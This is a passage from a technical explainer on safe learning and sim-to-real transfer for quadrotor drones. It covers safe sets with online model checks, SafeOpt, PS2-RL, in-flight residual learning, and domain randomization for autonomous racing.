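which has a 95% probability of containing the true disturbance at that state, if the statistical assumptions hold.

The new range can enlarge or shrink the safe set. In the braking example, suppose the data give a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. The worst disturbance is now about −0.6, so the drone can brake at no less than 3.4 m/s² and needs at most 0.59 m to stop. The state at 0.7 m, which was outside the old set, is inside the new one. If the mean were −1.8 instead, the worst disturbance would be about −2.0 and the drone could need 1 m to stop. A drone descending at 2 m/s at a height of 0.9 m would then be outside the new set, although it was inside the old one.

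### Checking the model between updates

Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or longer, and the drone keeps flying in the meantime. During this time, software compares each new measurement with the range behind the current safe set. It calculates λ(x), the probability that the true disturbance at the drone's current state lies in that range, given all the data so far. The switching rule then has two conditions:

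command = the learner's command, if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ_0

command = the safe control, otherwise

λ starts at 95% and changes as measurements arrive. In the example with a mean of −0.4, suppose new data move the estimate to −0.55 while the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The old range now has only about a 68% probability of containing the true value. If the engineers had set the threshold λ_0 at 80%, the safe control would take over, even though the drone was still inside the computed set.

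The safe control can still work when the model it comes from is in doubt, because V defines many nested safe regions. The states with V ≥ 0.3, for example, form a smaller region that the controller can also keep the drone inside. If the model is wrong near the floor but right on that region's boundary, a drone already inside can stay there. Increasing V moves the drone toward regions where the model may still be right.

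Fisac and colleagues derived a strong version of the check, which estimates the probability that at least one such boundary is correct along its whole length. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once, too few for a useful estimate, so in flight they used λ, which concerns only the current state. This gives a weaker guarantee, that with probability at least λ the safe control will keep V from falling at that state.

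### Three flight experiments

In the first experiment, the Pelican started in mid-air with all its gains at zero, so it began to fall. The task was to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The disturbance range was fixed at ±1.5 m/s², with no updates and no online check. As the drone approached the floor, the safe control applied full thrust and stopped it just above the ground. The learner kept failing for a while and the safe control had to intervene repeatedly, but the drone never hit the floor during the experiment. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb toward its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the commanded heights.

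The safe control was still intervening during fast descents at that point, so the flight does not show that the learned gains were safe on their own.

The second experiment added the updates and the online check, and started from hand-tuned gains. After 10 seconds of flight, the software built a new disturbance range and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large because it relied on little data. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new range, and the check intervened several times, keeping the drone away from the ground. A third set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size. The drone then resumed its task, and the check did not intervene again.

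The second set could be wrong partly because the 95% figure applies to each state separately. A range can be right for most states and still wrong for some that the drone visits.

The third experiment tested a disturbance that was missing from the model. The Hummingbird followed a slow up-and-down path. The range allowed for model error was ±2 m/s², which comfortably covered the drone's normal error. At about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on an electric fan on the ground, aimed at the drone from the side and slightly upward. The airflow was stronger near the floor. The drone used some of its thrust to hold its attitude and sideways position, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

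Without the online check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safe control was still active. With the check, the software detected the mismatch and the drone stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight. These results are strong evidence that a computed safe set can fail when conditions change, but weaker evidence of how reliably the check works, because the comparison shows one flight path with the check and one without.

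### Slower learning and larger grids

The safe control slowed learning in the first experiment. The algorithm learned from the results of its own commands, and while the safe control was flying the drone, the data contained little information about what those commands would have done. A larger safe set reduces this problem but requires a narrower disturbance range.

A safe set that allows for a wide range of wind speeds can leave a drone nearly unable to do its task. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone flying among buildings, with wind that grew stronger toward street level, and ran 50 flights for each method. When the safe set assumed the strongest wind everywhere, no flight broke a limit, but the drone often never left its starting area. When the software chose a safe set to match the wind it had just measured, 96% of flights broke a limit, because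 the wind strengthened as the drone descended.

The proposed method measures how fast the wind is changing and assumes it will keep growing at that rate. Violations fell to 2%, and the drone got closer to its goals than with either alternative. In tests with artificial disturbances, a real Crazyflie using this method completed five flights without a crash, but it crashed in four of five when the safe set matched the current disturbance.

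The other major limit is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, six need a trillion, and ten need 10^20. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than six state variables. Fisac and colleagues could recompute their set in 2 seconds only because the onboard controller had reduced the problem to two variables.

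The 2026 method speeds up the calculation by starting from the previous safe set. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, it updated the set two to five times a second while the robots flew or drove, and it adapted to new obstacles and unexpected wind. The full safety guarantee holds only once the calculation has converged, and the method still needs a grid.

A neural network can replace the grid, but its errors weaken the guarantee. In the simulated city, the method of Tonkens and colleagues had a violation rate of 34% with a neural network and 2% with a grid. They attribute most of the difference to the network's errors, and many of the violations occurred outside the windy areas.

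### Tuning gains from a safe starting point

SafeOpt does not model the drone's motion. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used it to tune two gains on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a commercial quadrotor. Each trial was a 5-second flight with fixed gains, scored on how well the drone moved 1 meter sideways.

SafeOpt also uses a Gaussian process, but to predict the score for each pair of gains instead of the disturbance at each state. It starts from gains that are known to be safe, and it treats a new pair as safe only if

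predicted score − 2 × standard deviation ≥ the minimum acceptable score.

Among these safe pairs, the algorithm considers those that might be the best and those whose trial might show that other pairs are safe, and it tries the one whose score is most uncertain. The safe region grows outward from the starting gains as trials show more pairs to be safe. In 30 trials, the algorithm found much better gains and never tried a pair that scored below the minimum. An ordinary optimizer would have begun with the pair (0.1, 0.1), which makes the drone unstable.

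This protection is looser than enforcing an altitude limit at every moment. It assumes that an unstable drone will score badly, and nothing intervenes if a trial goes wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by the same researchers, extends the method to several separate constraints but still requires a safe starting point. The method is better suited to tuning a few gains than to training a neural network with thousands of parameters, because each trial is a real flight that provides information mainly about similar settings.

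The factor of 2 in the formula is another weakness. SafeOpt's theory specifies how to calculate this factor, but users often choose a convenient number instead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this removes the theoretical guarantee. They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function and found that such shortcuts can cause safety violations.

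### A provable safe set for ten state variables

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a hard guarantee for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, far too many for a grid. Their method, PS2-RL, never computes the whole safe set. It checks only whether the drone could recover from where it is now:

1. Engineers choose a small region around a stable hover, in which a simple controller provably keeps the drone.
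2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach that region within 2 seconds without breaking a limit.
3. At each step of a flight, software simulates the backup policy from the current state. The state is in the safe set if the simulated drone reaches the hover region in time and within the limits.
4. If the main policy's command would put this recovery at risk, the software replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

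The backup policy does not need a proof of its own. If it is poor, fewer simulated recoveries succeed and the safe set shrinks, but the states left in it are still safe. Yun and colleagues compared this kind of set with one computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a grid method, on a simpler vehicle with three state variables. On the cross-section they examined, the backup policy's set contained 98% of the states in the Hamilton-Jacobi set.

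The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 m while staying under a 3 m ceiling, so it could not follow the path exactly. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 flights. The position errors below are averages over the middle half of the ten training runs.

| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Position error |
|---|---|---|
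| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery policy | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Limit on average cost (SAC-Lagrangian) | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

Training with the large penalty came close to perfect safety, with a worst violation of only 4 mm. PS2-RL's practical advantage was that the drone flew about twice as accurately, and it also came with a proof that the drone would stay below the ceiling in the model. Much of that accuracy came from the learned backup policy, which gave the main policy more room to maneuver because it could recover from 84% of the relevant test states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one.

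Training took 40 minutes for the backup policy and 12.75 hours for the main policy on one NVIDIA V100, a 2017 data-center graphics processor. Each decision in flight took 0.62 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between commands. Adding two side walls alongside the ceiling raised the decision time to 0.82 milliseconds, and every test flight still stayed within the limits.

When Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer from their most accurate policy, it crossed the ceiling on all 1,000 test flights, by an average of 0.49 m at the highest point. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it also gave 100% safety, but training with the layer reduced tracking errors by 41 to 45%.

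The proof assumes an exact model of the drone and no disturbance, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real aircraft. Fisac and colleagues handled an unknown disturbance on a real drone, but with only two state variables. An unexpected fan would also invalidate the PS2-RL guarantee, and the method has no online check to detect it.

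## Small drones that learn from real flights

The PS2-RL proof covers only the drone in the model, and flying a real drone is one way to find out how it differs from its model. Engineers who train a policy on real flights have to decide how many failures they can accept. Gandhi and colleagues wanted as many crashes as possible because they used them as training data, and their drone crashed 11,500 times.

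### Collisions as training data

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, detected each impact with an accelerometer. It then used a camera to return to the starting point and set off in another random direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. On average, it hit something every 12.5 seconds of flight.

Software labeled the images leading up to each crash, marking the earliest as safe to fly toward and the latest as unsafe, and discarding the ones in between. Recordings of human pilots could not have supplied the unsafe images, because good pilots avoid obstacles. Gandhi and colleagues also doubted that a simulator could supply them, since simulated images of cluttered rooms differed too much from real ones. After the network learned from the random flights, it steered the drone to collect more data, and the new crashes showed where it still made mistakes.

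The network predicts only whether flying straight ahead is safe. To steer, the software runs it separately on the whole camera image, its left part and its right part. If the whole image looks clear enough, the drone moves forward while turning toward the clearer side. Otherwise it stops and turns until the view ahead is clear.

In the six test environments, the drone flew an average of 22 to 115 meters before a collision, compared with 3 to 26 meters for the method based on estimated depth. The largest relative improvement was in a corridor with glass doors, where the drone flew about nine times as far (28 meters against 3). Depth estimates tend to miss glass, but the network had learned from collisions with it. The averages are rough because each comes from five flights. The drone had also collected training data in two of the six environments before the tests.

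*Collision Replay* (2021) later used this kind of data slightly more effectively by predicting how many steps remained before the collision. On the original near-or-far task, its accuracy score was 0.86 against 0.85 when "near" meant within two steps of a collision, and 0.66 against 0.62 when it meant within eight.

### Correcting a simulator during flight

Newer projects need much less flying because they use flight data to correct a simulator and then train the policy there. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, did this at the University of Zurich. Their starting policy came from about 15 seconds of training in a very simple simulator, which left out air resistance and motor delays. The drone then took off and repeated this loop without landing:

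1. **Fly.** The policy sends 50 commands a second for total thrust and rotation rates. A buffer keeps the last 2 seconds of flight data for hovering, or the last 5 seconds for following a path.
2. **Fit the residual.** The residual is the measured acceleration minus the acceleration that the simple model predicted. Every 3 seconds, three small neural networks train to predict it from the drone's state and command, and the software averages their predictions.
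3. **Correct the simulator.** The simulator adds the predicted residual to the simple model's acceleration.
4. **Update the policy.** Every 5 seconds, the policy trains for about 1.5 seconds in the corrected simulator.
5. **Send it back.** The new policy takes over the real drone, and the loop continues.

Fisac and colleagues used the same subtraction to measure the disturbance on their quadrotor. They used the result to redraw the safe set, while Pan and colleagues use it to retrain the policy. Some racing-drone projects also fit residuals, but they do so before deployment.

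The policy can train in 1.5 seconds because the simulator is differentiable. Besides calculating where the drone will go, it calculates how that would change if the policy changed slightly. Suppose the drone should hover, the policy is a single number b that adds upward acceleration, and the residual is a downward push of 2 m/s². After one second, the drone's height error is

½(b − 2) meters,

so with b = 0 the drone is 1 meter too low. The simulator also gives the slope, which is half a meter of height for each 1 m/s² added to b. The software can therefore move b straight toward 2, whereas PPO would try random variations and compare their scores. In the real system, the software calculates such slopes for every weight in the policy network, through all 150 steps of a 3-second simulated flight. This is called backpropagation through time.

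Pan and colleagues take the slopes from the simple model alone and ignore how the residual would change. Including that effect slowed training by about 30% with no clear benefit.

### How quickly the drone adapts

The adaptation time of about 5 seconds includes only policy training, which takes three updates of 1.5 seconds each. The updates come 5 seconds apart, so the drone flies for about 15 seconds while it adapts.

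Pan and colleagues measured the errors before and after adaptation in a more realistic simulator. In the hardest test, they added a constant disturbance of 2 m/s² along each of the three axes, a total of about a third of gravity. They compared their method with DATT, a policy that receives a running estimate of the disturbance but whose network stays fixed. DATT had trained for about 2 hours on disturbances of up to 1 m/s² per axis.

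| Simulated task with the large push | Error before adaptation | Error after adaptation | Error with DATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 1.23 m | 0.11 m | 0.23 m |
| Circle | 1.48 m | 0.35 m | Crashed |
| Figure eight | 1.36 m | 0.14 m | Crashed |
| Hover using image features | 1.38 m | 0.21 m | Not tested |

Adaptation reduced the hovering error from 0.33 m to less than 0.01 m under a push of 0.5 m/s² per axis. When the push reversed direction every 15 seconds, the drone recovered within two updates of each reversal.

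DATT's crashes are deployment violations by a fixed policy flying in conditions it was not trained for. It did well in the conditions it was trained for. With no push, it followed the circle with an error of 0.06 m, compared with 0.17 m for the adapted policy. Learning in flight therefore has the clearest advantage when engineers did not anticipate a disturbance.

The real tests used a 190-gram drone and a 600-gram one. Pan and colleagues attached a stand to the smaller drone, which raised its weight to 260 grams, and aimed a fan at it. The stand made the wind forces uneven, so they depended on how the drone was moving. The hovering policy still compensated within two or three updates. The larger drone flew a figure eight badly at first because the simple model matched it poorly, but it improved within a few updates.

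Adaptation can't prevent the first violation, since the software needs data from a disturbance before it can correct for one. In the simulated hover test, the unadapted policy settled more than a meter from its target. A real drone in that situation would need at least a meter of free space to avoid a collision until the policy improved.

Errors can also compound in this loop, because a noisy or biased residual produces a worse policy, which then determines what data the drone collects next. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the drone could deliberately fly where the residual is most uncertain. That might improve the model, but it would also move some exploration back to the real aircraft.

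### Raising the speed step by step

In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, used a similar loop to make a 192-gram drone fly faster. The starting policy again trained for only seconds on a simple model, and it reached a peak speed of 2.0 m/s on the real drone on a back-and-forth course.

The residual now covers rotation as well as acceleration, because errors in rotation matter more at high speed. Each simulated flight now starts from a state the real drone has just been in and lasts only a short time, because small prediction errors build up over a long simulation and a policy could learn to exploit them.

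Each update takes about 9 seconds on a workstation beside the flying area, 3 for the residual and 6 for the policy. The drone keeps flying meanwhile, because running the policy takes only about a tenth of a millisecond per command.

A single number, α, sets the pace. The drone follows a path of fixed shape, and α stretches or compresses the time allowed for it. Halving α halves the lap time, doubles the speed and quadruples the acceleration that the path requires. After each stretch of flight, the software adjusts α to reduce

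J(α) = λ_speed · α + λ_safe · Σ Ψ(E_k(α) − E_max).

E_k(α) is the predicted tracking error at step k, or how far the drone would be from where it should be, and E_max is the error threshold. The weights λ_speed and λ_safe balance speed against accuracy. The function Ψ is close to zero while the error is well below the threshold and rises steadily once the error exceeds it.

The software uses the latest flight and the corrected model to estimate how the error would have changed if α had been slightly different, so it can predict the error at a new speed without flying at that speed. When the drone tracks the path well, the first term dominates and α falls, but when the error is too large, the second term dominates and α rises, which slows the drone down.

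This makes the threshold a soft constraint. Ψ has the form (1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κz)), where z is the error minus the threshold and κ sets how sharply the penalty's slope rises around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35 m and κ = 20, the slope is under 1% of its maximum at an error of 0.10 m, 50% at the threshold and 88% at 0.45 m. The pace settles where the added penalty for going faster equals the added reward, and if λ_speed is high enough, the error at that pace exceeds the threshold. The threshold also applies only to distance from the path, so it protects the drone from a wall only if the path leaves enough room.

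On their project page, Ren and colleagues give results for one run of the released software on a figure eight. The run appears to be simulated, since its final lap is faster than any they report for the real drone.

| Iteration | α | Lap time | Tracking error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 8.34 s | 0.85 m |
| 1 | 0.974 | 8.12 s | 0.16 m |
| 2 | 0.697 | 5.80 s | 0.05 m |
| 4 | 0.444 | 3.70 s | 0.07 m |
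| 6 | 0.325 | 2.70 s | 0.05 m |
| 8 | 0.255 | 2.12 s | 0.15 m |
| 10 | 0.250 | 2.08 s | 0.07 m |

The slowest lap had the largest error, more than twice the 0.35 m threshold, because the policy had not yet learned from any flight data. The first update cut the error by about 80% at almost the same speed, and the speed rose quickly only after that. Later errors stayed well below the threshold, but these are averages over a lap, so the error could have been briefly larger.

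### Results on the real drone

After about 100 seconds of flight, the real drone's peak speed had risen from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s on the back-and-forth course and from 2.2 to 7.2 m/s on the figure eight. It flew a figure-eight lap in 2.60 seconds, compared with a best possible time of 2.24 seconds, calculated for an ideal drone with the same command limits and no delays. On the back-and-forth course it took 2.30 seconds, compared with an ideal 1.49. Ren and colleagues attribute this larger gap mainly to delays, abrupt reversals and air resistance.

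In the final laps, the policy often commanded the fastest rotation the controller software allowed, 6 radians (about one full turn) per second. The motors could have turned the drone somewhat faster.

Ren and colleagues also clipped the tips of the propellers, added a 60-gram load, and then did both at once. Tracking errors were large right after each change and fell sharply after one update. The drone then sped up again, but to a lower top speed than when it was intact. In another test, it had to fly past three landmarks with a fan blowing across the route. Two minutes of learning cut its flight time from 12 seconds to 7.

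They describe the learning as running without human intervention, but they don't report how many crashes occurred. The flights show that the method can work on a real drone, but they don't show how often the drone violated constraints during training.

In simulated tests, every version that adjusted the pace kept its tracking error below 0.35 m, including one with no residual, so the pace adjustment kept the error down. The residual made the drone accurate enough to fly faster. In a simulated wind of 5 m/s, the full method reached 6.8 m/s, while the version without the residual reached only 4.7 m/s.

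### A policy trained during a throw

In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) threw a Crazyflie by hand and trained a policy from scratch while the drone was in the air. Training had to produce the policy before the drone hit the floor, and a drone falling from rest drops 1.2 meters in half a second.

The software tracked the throw and predicted the drone's state half a second ahead. It then trained a randomly initialized network in a differentiable simulator, starting the simulated flights near the predicted state. Training took 0.37 seconds on a workstation and used 180,000 simulated steps. The workstation sent the trained network to the drone by radio, and the network took control of the four motors.

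Radio speed was a serious constraint. The network had only two hidden layers of 8 neurons and 276 adjustable numbers, but sending it over the Crazyflie's standard radio protocol, at about 600 numbers a second, would have taken 0.46 seconds, nearly the whole time available. Modified software raised the rate to about 8,400 numbers a second. In an earlier version of *Crazyflow*, the measured transfer time was 0.05 seconds.

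The drone recovered in 17 of 20 throws, or 85%. With so few throws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. Schuck and colleagues don't describe how the drone failed in the other three. They say the ceiling limited the success rate because higher throws would have given the drone more time to recover.

They also removed one propeller guard and fitted a lighter battery without updating the simulator to match. The drone recovered in 16 of 20 throws, too small a drop from the earlier 17 to mean much.

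In a third set, they trained the policy on random simulated throws instead of the predicted state, and it again succeeded 17 times out of 20. This shows the network had learned to recover from throws in general. It also suggests that this task did not require training in mid-air, because a policy that uses no information from the throw could have been trained beforehand. The experiment is better evidence of how fast training has become than of a benefit from learning in flight.

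### Where the exploration happens

In all three newer projects, most of the trial and error happens in a simulator. For each update, Pan and colleagues run 45,000 simulated steps, equal to 15 minutes of flight, to learn from at most 5 seconds of real data. The throw policy trained on about 6 minutes of simulated flight in 0.37 seconds. Crashes in the simulator do no damage, and the real drone mainly supplies measurements.

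Even so, the real drone is the first to test each new policy in real air. What it tries for the first time differs between the projects:

| Project | Real data used for learning | What the real drone tries for the first time | Real failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | About 40 hours of flight | Random directions until it hits something | 11,500 collisions |
| Pan and colleagues | The last 2 to 5 seconds of flight | A retrained policy on the same task | No count |
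| Ren and colleagues | About 100 seconds of flight | A retrained policy at a higher speed | No count |
| Schuck and colleagues | The drone's motion during the throw | A policy that has never flown | 3 of 20 throws |

A retrained policy can be worse than the one it replaces if the residual is wrong. Raising the speed adds to this risk because it takes the drone into conditions its data do not cover. Ren and colleagues note that their residual learns only from stable flight, so the model is least reliable near the drone's limits, and each speed increase moves the drone closer to them. Raising the speed in small steps helps because the model then has to be right only slightly beyond the latest data.

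The throw policy depended on earlier measurements by Schuck and colleagues, who mounted the drones on a force sensor to measure thrust and used flight data to estimate air resistance and how the drone's weight is distributed. The policy did not change once it was on the drone, so the three failures were deployment violations. Each throw used a newly trained network, so the 85% describes the training procedure and not any one policy.

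Better simulators have also weakened the case for collecting real collisions. Schuck and colleagues filmed their flying area with a phone for 10 minutes and built a realistic visual model of it. A camera-based policy trained in this model for about 14 minutes, then flew the real drone to chosen positions with no further training. The task was easier than that of Gandhi and colleagues, whose drone flew through places where it had not been trained, but the training required no real collisions.

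### Why these crashes are affordable

The drones carry little kinetic energy. The 192-gram drone has 0.4 joules at its starting speed of 2.0 m/s and 5.1 joules at 7.3 m/s, its speed at the end of training. The higher figure is about the same as for a 1-kilogram bag dropped from half a meter. A five-ton aircraft at 100 m/s has 25 million joules. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a crash at the end of the drone's training would still be 13 times as energetic as one at the start.

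Repairs are also cheap and quick, as with the replaceable hull that Gandhi and colleagues used. An hour of repair after each of their 11,500 collisions would have taken more than five years of full-time work.

Researchers can keep people out of an indoor flying area, and many laboratories hang nets around it to catch drones that lose control, so a stray drone damages only itself. Gandhi and colleagues made an exception and flew their finished policy around moving people, which would be hard to justify with a heavier aircraft. A crewed jet has none of these protections, but one has also flown with a controller that learned in the air.

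Motion capture makes crashes less likely. Cameras around the room measured the Zurich drones' positions 100 times a second, so the policies had reliable position data even during violent maneuvers. The measurements were also accurate enough to fit a residual from a few seconds of flight. Outdoors, a drone has to rely on satellite navigation or its own sensors. Ren and colleagues warn that aggressive flight can make onboard measurements noisier and slower to arrive, and their speed adjustment does not yet account for this.

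## Racing drones and an interceptor trained only in simulation

The drone that Ren and colleagues trained in flight had about 5 joules of kinetic energy at its fastest. The drone that won the 2025 autonomous race in Abu Dhabi weighed 966 grams and reached 28 m/s, giving it about 385 joules of kinetic energy. It also flew without motion capture to track its position. Crashing such a drone thousands of times would be dangerous and expensive, so engineers train racing policies in simulators and then fly them on the real drone without further training, which they call zero-shot transfer.

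### How much flying the training would take

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology trained each of their racing policies for 100 million steps of 0.01 seconds, or about 278 hours of simulated flight. In real tests, three 12-second flights nearly emptied a battery. At that rate, the same training on a real drone would take about 28,000 battery charges. They trained nine policies, for a total of 2,500 simulated flight hours.

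Each simulated flight lasted at most 12 seconds, so each policy flew at least 83,000 times. Ferede and colleagues don't report how many ended in a crash, but an untrained network sending arbitrary commands to four motors rarely stays in the air for long.

Simulators get through this flying quickly by running many copies of the drone at once. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a drone to catch another drone in a net. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel on a desktop computer with one graphics card and completed 2 billion steps in about 95 minutes. A real drone would need about 5,600 hours, or 230 days of nonstop flight, to complete the same steps. The simulation ran 3,500 times faster than real time overall, but each copy ran only 3.4 times faster, so most of the speedup came from running the copies in parallel.

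A simulator can also start a flight from any state. For most of their race policies, the Delft team started the simulated drone at random positions throughout the hall, facing random directions, so the policies trained on situations that rarely occur in a normal lap.

Simulation can be useful even when it saves little time. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based racing policy with an algorithm that learns from far fewer steps. It used 17 million steps at 90 per second, or 52 hours of flight, and training took about 50 hours. A real drone flying nonstop could have collected the data in about the same time, but only if it survived every crash.

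### What simulators leave out

A policy can only learn to handle what its simulator contains. Seven effects often cause trouble when simulators omit them or get them wrong:

| Effect | What happens on the real aircraft | Limits at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drag at speed | Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so a model fitted to slow flight underestimates it | Distance to gates and walls |
| Rotor interaction | Air from one rotor disturbs the others, and a steep descent takes the drone into its own downwash | Tilt, and the altitude floor in a dive |
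| Ground effect | The same rotor speed gives more thrust near the ground | Height and speed limits during takeoff, landing and low passes |
| Motor lag | The rotors take time to reach the commanded speed | Rotation rate, distance to gates |
| Falling battery voltage | The maximum thrust drops during the flight | Altitude floor, especially when pulling out of a dive |
| Stall (fixed wings) | Lift falls once the angle of attack is too large | Angle of attack, altitude floor |
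| Sensor delay | The policy reacts to where the aircraft was | Distance to gates and other aircraft |

Several of these effects are small at low speed. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Delft drone that won in Abu Dhabi. After seeing data from faster flights, the team added a drag term that grows with the square of speed. With their coefficient for forward motion, this term slows the drone by 0.4 m/s² at 10 m/s but by 3.3 m/s², a third of gravity, at 28 m/s. If a simulator left it out, the real drone at 28 m/s would be 0.4 meters behind its predicted position after half a second, unless the policy corrected for it. The race gates were only 0.75 meters from center to edge.

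Delays also matter more at high speed. The race drone's motors take 25 milliseconds to complete 63% of a change in rotor speed, and at 28 m/s the drone covers 0.7 meters in that time. Both Delft simulators include this lag. The SkyDreamer simulator also delays camera images by 33 milliseconds and commands by 11 milliseconds.

The MonoRace simulator calculates thrust from rotor speeds and the drone's motion through the air. Its formula has no term for the effects of height above the ground or of one rotor on another, so the policy has to tolerate these effects without explicit training on them.

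Simulators can also omit limits unrelated to aerodynamics. An early MonoRace policy learned to switch the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum power. This worked well in a simulator that did not model heat, but it overheated the real motors. Verraest and colleagues had the same problem. Both teams solved it by penalizing abrupt changes in the motor commands.

### Correcting the simulator before the race

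Early autonomous racing drones were slower than human pilots on comparable tracks. The fastest entry in a 2016 competition flew at 0.6 m/s, and the 2019 winner of a different series peaked at 9.2 m/s.

Swift, a system from the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first to race at the level of human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how its training combined simulation with data from real flights. Swift won several races against each of three human champions, two of whom had won the world titles of international leagues. According to Bahnam and colleagues, it also set the fastest time on the track, with peak speeds of around 22 m/s.

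Swift's engineers used a residual model to make its simulator more realistic. The drone estimated its position from cameras and motion sensors, and these estimates were sometimes wrong. Motion capture recorded its true position during real flights, and the residual was the difference between the estimated and true positions. A model fitted to these residuals can add realistic errors to a simulator, so that the policy learns to fly with them. Swift's engineers fitted their model before the races, whereas Pan and colleagues later refitted theirs in flight.

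The Abu Dhabi organizers prohibited motion capture, so the Delft team relied mainly on domain randomization.

### Randomizing the simulator

*Deep Drone Racing* (2019) had already used domain randomization, varying the lighting, viewpoint, background and gate appearance in simulated images. On real tracks, the resulting network performed about as well as one trained on real images.

Ferede and colleagues applied the same idea to the physics. At the start of each simulated flight, the software multiplies each physical parameter, such as drag or motor strength, by a random factor between 1 − p and 1 + p. With p = 20%, a drag coefficient of 0.16 becomes a value between 0.128 and 0.192. Training then looks for the policy π that

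maximizes E_θ[ J(π, θ) ],

where θ is the set of parameters, J is the average reward on a drone with those parameters, and E_θ is the average over all the random drones.

They tested four values of p on two real racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They also trained one policy on a much wider range that covered both drones. In the real tests, the policies trained for one drone flew only that drone, while the wide-range policy flew both. Each policy made three 12-second flights on each drone it was tested on. The table gives the average number of gates the drone passed per flight:

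| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 6 | 59 | 10 |
| 10% | 46 | 39 | 58 | 46 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 | 58 | 48 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 42 |
| Wide range for both drones | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The policies trained without randomization flew best in the simulator, where they crashed on only 0.6% and 2.0% of flights. On the real drones, they failed on all six flights.

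A little randomization fixed this, but more made the drones slower, because a policy that has to work with weak motors cannot fully use strong ones. The 5-inch drone averaged 8.7 m/s with 10% randomization and 7.0 m/s with 30%.

Randomization also helps only within the range it covers. In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of flights on the other, even with 30% randomization, because the two drones' parameters were too far apart.

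Gavin and colleagues used no randomization, and their policies still flew real drones in an indoor arena. One likely reason is that these policies command total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller converts them into motor commands. Such a controller can compensate for small differences between motors. The Delft policies command the motors directly, which Bahnam and colleagues prefer because a conventional controller becomes unpredictable when the motors are near their limits.

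### Measuring the drone

System identification means estimating the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real aircraft. It reduces the uncertainty that randomization has to cover. Ferede and colleagues flew each drone by hand, recorded its motion and motor speeds, and fitted the parameters to the data. For the race drone, the Delft team also removed the propellers, threw the drone so that it spun in free fall, and used its gyroscope to measure how rotation about one axis affects the others.

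Measuring a drone's behavior takes engineering time and real flights, and the results are reliable only for the kind of flying in the data. A team has to fly fast to measure how its drone behaves at high speed, but it needs a good policy to fly that fast. On the race drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and rotations differed substantially from the simulator's and sometimes fell outside the 30% range, but the drone still completed the lap. Most of its policies had trained with at least 40% randomization on most parameters, though the fastest policy used less on some of those parameters.

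### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

The race took place in April 2025 in a 100-by-30-meter hall. Each drone had to fly two laps through 11 gates using one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. The teams could not measure the track precisely.

The Delft drone won the time trial for autonomous drones, and its fastest completion time was 16.56 seconds. It then beat three world champions to win a knockout tournament against human pilots. The best human time in the published tournament results was 19.14 seconds. None of the drone's three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone didn't record one in the final either.

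In a separate race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone came third because it hit another team's drone while lapping it. It had never trained with other drones and could not detect them, so randomizing the physics further would not have taught it to keep its distance.

The team trained several policies and named each after its best time, so M16 took about 16 seconds and M23 about 23. The slower policies were more reliable. M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), while M17, which won the time trial, completed 5 of 7. Most of M23's failures came from hardware or development problems. If its flights were independent, its true success rate could be between about 76% and 95%.

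### Why rare crashes remain

The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly. In simulation with 30% randomization, every policy succeeded on roughly 90% of flights. On the real drone, average completion times were close to the simulated ones, but many of the crashes had causes the simulator did not model.

A drone's average error can change without its crash rate changing. Suppose a drone misses the center of a gate by 0.10 meters on 99 of every 100 passes, and by 1.5 meters on the remaining pass because its camera fails. The average error is 0.114 meters. If a better drag model cuts the usual error to 0.08 meters, the average falls by 17%, but the drone still hits a gate once in every hundred passes.

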